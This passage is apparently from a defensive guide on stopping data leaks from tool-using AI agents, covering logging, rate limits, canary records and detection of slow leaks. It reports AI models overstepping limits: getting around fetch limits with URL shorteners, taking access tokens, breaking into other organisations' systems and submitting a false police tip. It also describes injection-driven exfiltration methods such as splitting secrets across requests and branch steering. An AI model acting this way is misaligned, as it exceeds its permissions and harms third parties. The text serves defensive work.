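More precise tracking would help. Costa and colleagues discuss a method that looks for the parts of the context that influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those parts alone so that the new answer gets a less restrictive label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists newer attempts, including Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced a call's sensitive arguments. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) still finds the existing methods too slow for agents that must respond quickly, and calls for principled ways to relax labels when that is safe.

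Tasks that must send private data need exceptions. The courier has to receive the parcel number, so the operator can add the courier to that field's permitted readers without opening up the rest of the record. A monthly report that draws on 1,000 customers' records is harder to exempt, because the rule for combining readers leaves the support desk as the only permitted reader, even if the report contains only totals. Somebody has to decide that the totals are harmless and lift the restriction, a step called declassification.

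*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that leaves part of this decision to a language model. Software outside the agent intercepts every call that writes or shares something. When necessary, it has a separate model compare the protected records with the proposed output. That model never sees the conversation, so an outsider cannot use the conversation to persuade it. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the private items leaked, and the assistant completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their tests, so the results apply to outsiders who ask cleverly but not to hijacked agents.

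Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do this work. It is easier for a support desk than for a personal assistant, because one operator can write the rules for three tools and a few kinds of ticket.

Software can at least find some conflicts early. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, checks the planner's whole program before any tool runs. An operator could require, for instance, that no path through the program fetches from an unlisted site after a customer lookup. If a path does, the checker returns it as a counterexample and the planner tries to repair the program. This avoids failures halfway through a task, but the checker simplifies loops and may reject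 safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as which customer a record belongs to, still can't be checked until the program runs.

### What leaks through permitted calls

An agent's choice of which call to make can reveal private data even if none can enter the call's arguments, as in Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter theft from Claude. If the support agent may open any of eight fixed help pages after a lookup, each choice can reveal 3 bits of private data.

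CaMeL has this weakness too. Outside text can influence which branch of the program runs, though it can't add a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. In FIDES, an operator may decide that yes-or-no answers are small enough to release. The label records an answer's type but not how many answers came before it, so 1,600 yes-or-no answers could reveal a complete 200-byte record.

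Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover such leaks, but judged it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid every publicly visible call after a private read. A rate limit is a workable compromise because it still bounds the total leaked. With eight help pages to choose from, an agent that makes 60 fetches a minute would leak a whole record in nine minutes. An agent limited to one such fetch per ticket, at 50 tickets a day, would take eleven days.

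The limit also has to count refusals to act, since they can carry information. Shim and colleagues had an outsider give an assistant a list that mixed real and invented private records and ask it to tidy the list. The assistant declined to delete the real records, which revealed which ones were real. With live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of the items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. A quota on messages would hardly have limited this leak, because the assistant disclosed the records by leaving them in the list. A quota on edits to shared documents would at least restrict how many lists an outsider could test.

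### Meta's Rule of Two

Few operators will build a system of labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that looks at the session as a whole. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
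- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two requires supervision, such as human approval, for an agent that can process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change state or communicate externally. The rule is close to Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the trifecta's third element is only external communication, while Meta's also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a file.

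Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent's properties can change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet with [A] (untrusted input) and [C] (external communication), then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. This is a taint-dependent quota of zero outgoing messages. The rule doesn't require labels on individual data, but it can't distinguish one person's record from another's.

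Read literally, the rule would require a person to approve every reply from the support desk. But Meta allows an agent with [A] and [B] to email trusted recipients without approval. This exception arguably covers a support agent that can write only to the customer whose record it has read and fetch only that customer's tracking page.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that the rule restricts what agents can do and that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta concedes much of this in its post, citing users who blindly confirm a warning and background tasks where waiting for a person is impractical. For those cases, Meta is researching agents that supervise other agents. But a supervising model that reads the same untrusted text could be compromised by the same injection, and the Rule of Two exists because models cannot yet be relied on to resist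 injections.

An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. One with [A] and [C] but no sensitive access could still send spam, which Meta lists among the threats the rule doesn't address, although it expects an injection to have no meaningful impact on such an agent. An agent with [B] and [C] is safe only if its sources are trustworthy. Meta suggests filtering them by author, and the Salesforce leak shows why a company needs to do this even for its own database.

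## Logging calls and detecting slow leaks

A thief who stays below every limit on the support agent can keep taking data until somebody notices. A log of the agent's tool calls can help the operator notice sooner and work out afterwards whose data was stolen. How well this works depends on what each entry contains and which program writes it.

### What to record

The gateway can write one entry for every call, including the calls it refuses. For the fetch in the parcel task, the entry might look like this:

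| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 10:42:07, call 2 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry |
| Session and ticket | Session 8812, ticket 40317 | Groups the calls of one task |
| User and agent | Customer 55120, support agent | Adds up use across sessions |
| Tool and version | Fetch, 2.3 | Finds every call made through a bad release |
| Arguments, or their hash | The tracking address | Shows what left |
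| Destination | The courier's site, no redirects | Adds up what each recipient got |
| Credential used | None | Exposes keys the operator did not issue |
| Bytes sent | 42 | Reveals unusually large calls and slow totals |
| Private data read earlier | One record: name, street address, parcel number | Shows what the call could have leaked |
| Decision and rule | Allowed, courier rule | Shows which rules work and which get in the way |

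The list of earlier reads is easy to leave out, but it makes the other fields much more informative. For example, twelve digits in a web address could be anything, but if the agent has just read a customer's record containing the same digits, they are probably that customer's parcel number.

Storing a hash instead of the arguments keeps private data out of the log, but nobody can recover a leaked address from the hash. An investigator can only test guesses, for instance by hashing a particular customer's tracking address and looking for a match. The hash needs a secret key, like the ones a scanner uses for exact matching.

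The destination field also has to cover redirects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, these were limits on the length of an address, and several models got around them this way. A log of the addresses in the calls would show only the short links. The gateway should record every address in the redirect chain and count the bytes of the longest.

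In another case from the same investigation, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, then used them to query the map's server directly. The credential field would have helped here. The log should name the credential without storing its value. An unknown credential name would also reveal an upload to a thief's account on a permitted site.

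### Leaks that don't show in the answer

Operators who check only what an agent tells its user will miss most leaks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how many leaks this check misses. They ran an agent on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and placed a secret in its context. They then asked it to summarise a web page with injected instructions to send the secret to another server. The researchers also ran that server and recorded every request to it.

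They put the instructions in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all. Data reached the server in 423 runs (88%). The agent's answer looked harmless in 95% of those, so a check on the answer would have detected only about 21 leaks.

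The 88% probably overstates the risk for current agents. The test used one small model with a minimal system prompt, and Lan and colleagues describe the set-up as deliberately favourable to the attacker. They suspect stronger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more reliably. However, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt in a similar test. The 95% is more likely to hold elsewhere, since an agent can send a request and still write a good summary that doesn't mention it.

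Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot:

| | Secret sent whole | Secret sent in four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which data reached the server | 99% | 77% |
| Runs with sensitive data in the first request | 97% | 26% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting a secret across requests defeats filters that inspect one request at a time. The design of their filters supports this. One looked for words such as "password", and the other measured the entropy of values longer than ten characters, so a four-character piece would normally pass both. But they tested the filters only on secrets sent whole. They also don't report how often all four pieces arrived, so the 77% includes partial thefts.

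They also give a 26.3% chance that sensitive data appears in the first request of a split leak, but a 15.8% chance that it appears somewhere in the first three. One of these figures must be wrong, because by their own definition the chance cannot fall as the number of requests grows.

In a smaller test of defences, with 30 runs each, a warning in the system prompt reduced leaks from 100% to 67%, marking the page as untrusted data made no difference, and an allowlist stopped every request. Lan and colleagues also ran the agent on 120 harmless pages. None led to a request to the attacker's server, so they argue that network traffic is a very clean signal. That result was almost guaranteed, because the harmless pages gave the agent no reason to contact that server. In practice, an operator sees requests to many servers and doesn't know which one is an attacker's.

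### Comparing the log with network traffic

The gateway should write the log, because a hijacked agent can leave things out of its own account. For example, the task record kept by Microsoft's Copilot Cowork did not show the contents of the messages that leaked data. The agent should have no access to the log, and the gateway should be able to add entries but not change old ones. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that an entry edited later no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

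However, the gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so the operator needs a second record from the network, which an egress proxy can supply even in audit mode. A program can then compare the two and look for mismatches:

- A connection without a matching call means that some program has bypassed the gateway.
- A connection that carries far more data than the call suggests that the tool added something.
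- An email with more recipients in the mail provider's log than in the gateway's suggests a hidden copy. A nightly comparison could have exposed the theft by postmark-mcp on its first day.
- A call without a connection may be harmless, because the tool may have used a stored copy of a page. It can also mean that the tool runs on someone else's network, where the operator has no second record.

The second record would also have been useful in four break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During security tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found the break-ins later by searching the test transcripts. In an environment that should be offline, a single outgoing connection in a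 network log is enough to raise an alarm, without anyone having to interpret what the model wrote.

### How detection time limits the loss

A token bucket allows at most B + rT calls in a period of length T. If T runs from the first leaking call to the moment the operator stops the agent, and each call carries at most c bytes, then:

loss ≤ (B + rT) × c

The support agent's fetch tool has a bucket of ten tokens that gains one a minute, and each fetch carries up to 165 bytes. If the operator takes 20 minutes to detect and stop a leak, the agent can make at most 10 + 20 = 30 fetches, which can carry about 5 kB, or 25 customer records.

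| Time to detect and stop | Most fetches | Most data | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 10 | 1.7 kB | 8 |
| 20 minutes | 30 | 5 kB | 25 |
| 8 hours | 490 | 81 kB | 400 |
| A weekend (60 hours) | 3,610 | 600 kB | 3,000 |
| 72 days | 103,690 | 17 MB | 86,000 |

Most of the remaining loss comes from the burst when detection is fast, so lowering B then helps more than lowering r, but the burst hardly matters when detection is slow. A daily quota helps most when delays are long. At 100 fetches a day, the loss over 72 days falls from 86,000 records to about 5,900. Even immediate detection is too late to protect a password or key that fits in one fetch.

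The 20 minutes have to include the human response. Suppose a program checks the log every five minutes, an employee needs ten to investigate the alarm, and another five pass before the agent stops. If the program stops the agent automatically, the limit falls to 15 fetches, or 12 records, but a false alarm then interrupts service to customers. The program could instead block only outgoing calls, so that the agent can keep preparing replies while someone investigates.

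### A delay of 72 days

The delay in the table's last row comes from a real incident. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved homicide, and Claude submitted a false tip. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

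Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, according to the police department's statement. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police heard about it on 7 October. The police website had treated the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

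The tip contained invented information, so no private data was stolen. Anthropic says the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. But the tip was sent through an ordinary web form, which could have carried a customer record just as easily.

One of the four break-ins took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it left out a set that should have been included. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases of similar or greater severity. It discovered the police tip 19 days later. Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins, so a search for break-ins could easily have missed it.

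These delays come from a developer's tests, and a support desk with one agent has far less to search. Still, they show that keeping records is not enough to make T small. Someone has to decide in advance what to look for, and a program has to check for it continuously.

### Detecting slow leaks

Each call in a slow leak looks normal, so the operator has to examine totals. The simplest is a running total of bytes sent to each destination across all sessions, without a daily reset. If an agent sends 20 bytes a day to an unfamiliar site, no single call stands out, but after 60 days the total is 1,200 bytes, or six customer records. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests with one another for this reason. The gateway can also join the text sent to each destination and scan the result, which would reveal a password sent in four unencoded pieces. The scan wouldn't reveal a password that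 the agent had encoded first, although the byte count would still rise.

Totals by destination work less well on large shared sites. A thief's form on Google Forms has the same domain as everyone else's, so the gateway should keep a separate total for each account or form where it can see which one a call used.

The operator can also compare each tool with its own past. Suppose the support agent makes 50 fetches on an average day and 85 on its busiest. A thief who adds ten a day will probably never reach the quota of 100. A cumulative sum, a method that factories use to detect small shifts in production, can find the increase:

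1. Choose a daily allowance slightly above the average, such as 55 fetches.
2. At the end of each day, add that day's fetches to the running sum and subtract 55. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the sum passes 100.

Normally the sum stays near zero, and even three consecutive days at the peak of 85 fetches add only 90. With the thief's ten extra fetches a day, the average rises to 60 and the sum grows by about five a day, so the alarm comes after about 20 days. By then the thief has made 200 extra fetches, enough for 165 records. A thief who adds only four a day stays within the allowance, may never trigger the alarm, and could take about 1,200 records a year. Measuring fetches per ticket instead of per day would remove some of the normal variation and allow a tighter margin.

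The operator can also detect leaks by adding canary records, which are invented customers, to the database. No genuine ticket concerns an invented customer, so the lookup tool should never return one. If it does, an alarm can alert the operator before any data leaves. The gateway can search outgoing calls for the canaries' names too. If each canary has a working email address that the operator controls, a message to that address shows that the record has left, even through an unmonitored sink.

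If one record in every hundred is a canary and the thief takes records at random, the chance that n stolen records include at least one canary is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 22% for 25 records and 98% for 400. Canaries are therefore good for detecting bulk theft, but they won't detect a thief who asks only for one particular person's address. Reports that count customers have to exclude the canaries, and the list of canaries needs protection because a thief who has it can avoid them.

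Some canaries are files that contact the owner's server when somebody opens them. Raz and colleagues point out that this fails if the thief works offline or passes the file through a service that strips active content, as AI services typically do. A canary customer's name is ordinary text, so it survives copying, but somebody has to look for it.

### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when thefts are rare. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 is a hijacking, and a detector catches 90% of hijacked tickets but also flags 2% of honest ones. For 10,000 tickets, the results would be:

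| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |

Only nine of the 209 alarms, about 4%, are real. A company with 50 tickets a day would get roughly one alarm a day, which an employee could investigate properly. A company with 50,000 tickets would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

The false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Catching all ten hijackings instead of nine would barely change the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half. Requiring two different signals, such as a new destination and an unusual number of bytes, can also raise this share. If each signal has the accuracy above and they are independent, together they catch eight of the ten hijackings and flag only four honest tickets.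 In practice they are seldom independent, because a busy week in December can set off both. Waiting for a second signal can also take time, which increases T.

Another remedy is to use a quick check first and a careful one afterwards. In its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million (about 1.9%) for Claude to review. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours. The 9.2 million were not false accusations, since the first check looked only for internet access, not wrongdoing, but a broad first check can leave a great deal of material for the second.

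Canaries raise few false alarms, so it is reasonable to stop the agent automatically when one is triggered. An unusual total is weaker evidence, so the system might only reduce the agent's limits and alert an employee.

### Logs can leak too

A log that contains full arguments and replies is a copy of private data, and it can become a sink. At 50 tickets a day, each from a different customer, a year's log holds details of about 18,000 people, nearly a fifth of the database. Anyone who can read the log can get all those details at once, whatever quota applies to the lookup tool. Sending logs to an outside monitoring service is also egress, and it usually doesn't pass through the agent's gateway.

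The gateway should remove private data before it writes a log entry. It should never store passwords or keys, and it can replace a name and street address with the customer number. Removing private data later is less reliable because scanners miss too much of it. It is safer to log only the fields on an approved list.

Log entries also contain text from outsiders, including the addresses in calls that the gateway refused. If the log viewer loads images or link previews, opening an entry could complete the theft that the gateway had blocked. The viewer should show everything as plain text and have no internet access.

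An agent that reviews logs reads private data and possibly injected instructions, so under Meta's Rule of Two it should not be able to communicate externally. Its output could be limited to an entry's number and one of a few fixed verdicts.

Few employees need to read the full arguments of tool calls. An analyst can investigate most alarms with the destination, the byte count and the list of earlier reads, and can ask a colleague to approve access to the full arguments when those aren't enough. The log system should record that access too.

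Log entries should eventually expire, but if the operator deletes everything after 30 days, investigators will have no record of a leak discovered 72 days after it happened. The operator can instead delete the full arguments after 30 days and keep the other fields for a year. An investigator could then no longer read what a call contained, but could still see which customers' records the agent had read before making the call, so the company would know whom to warn.
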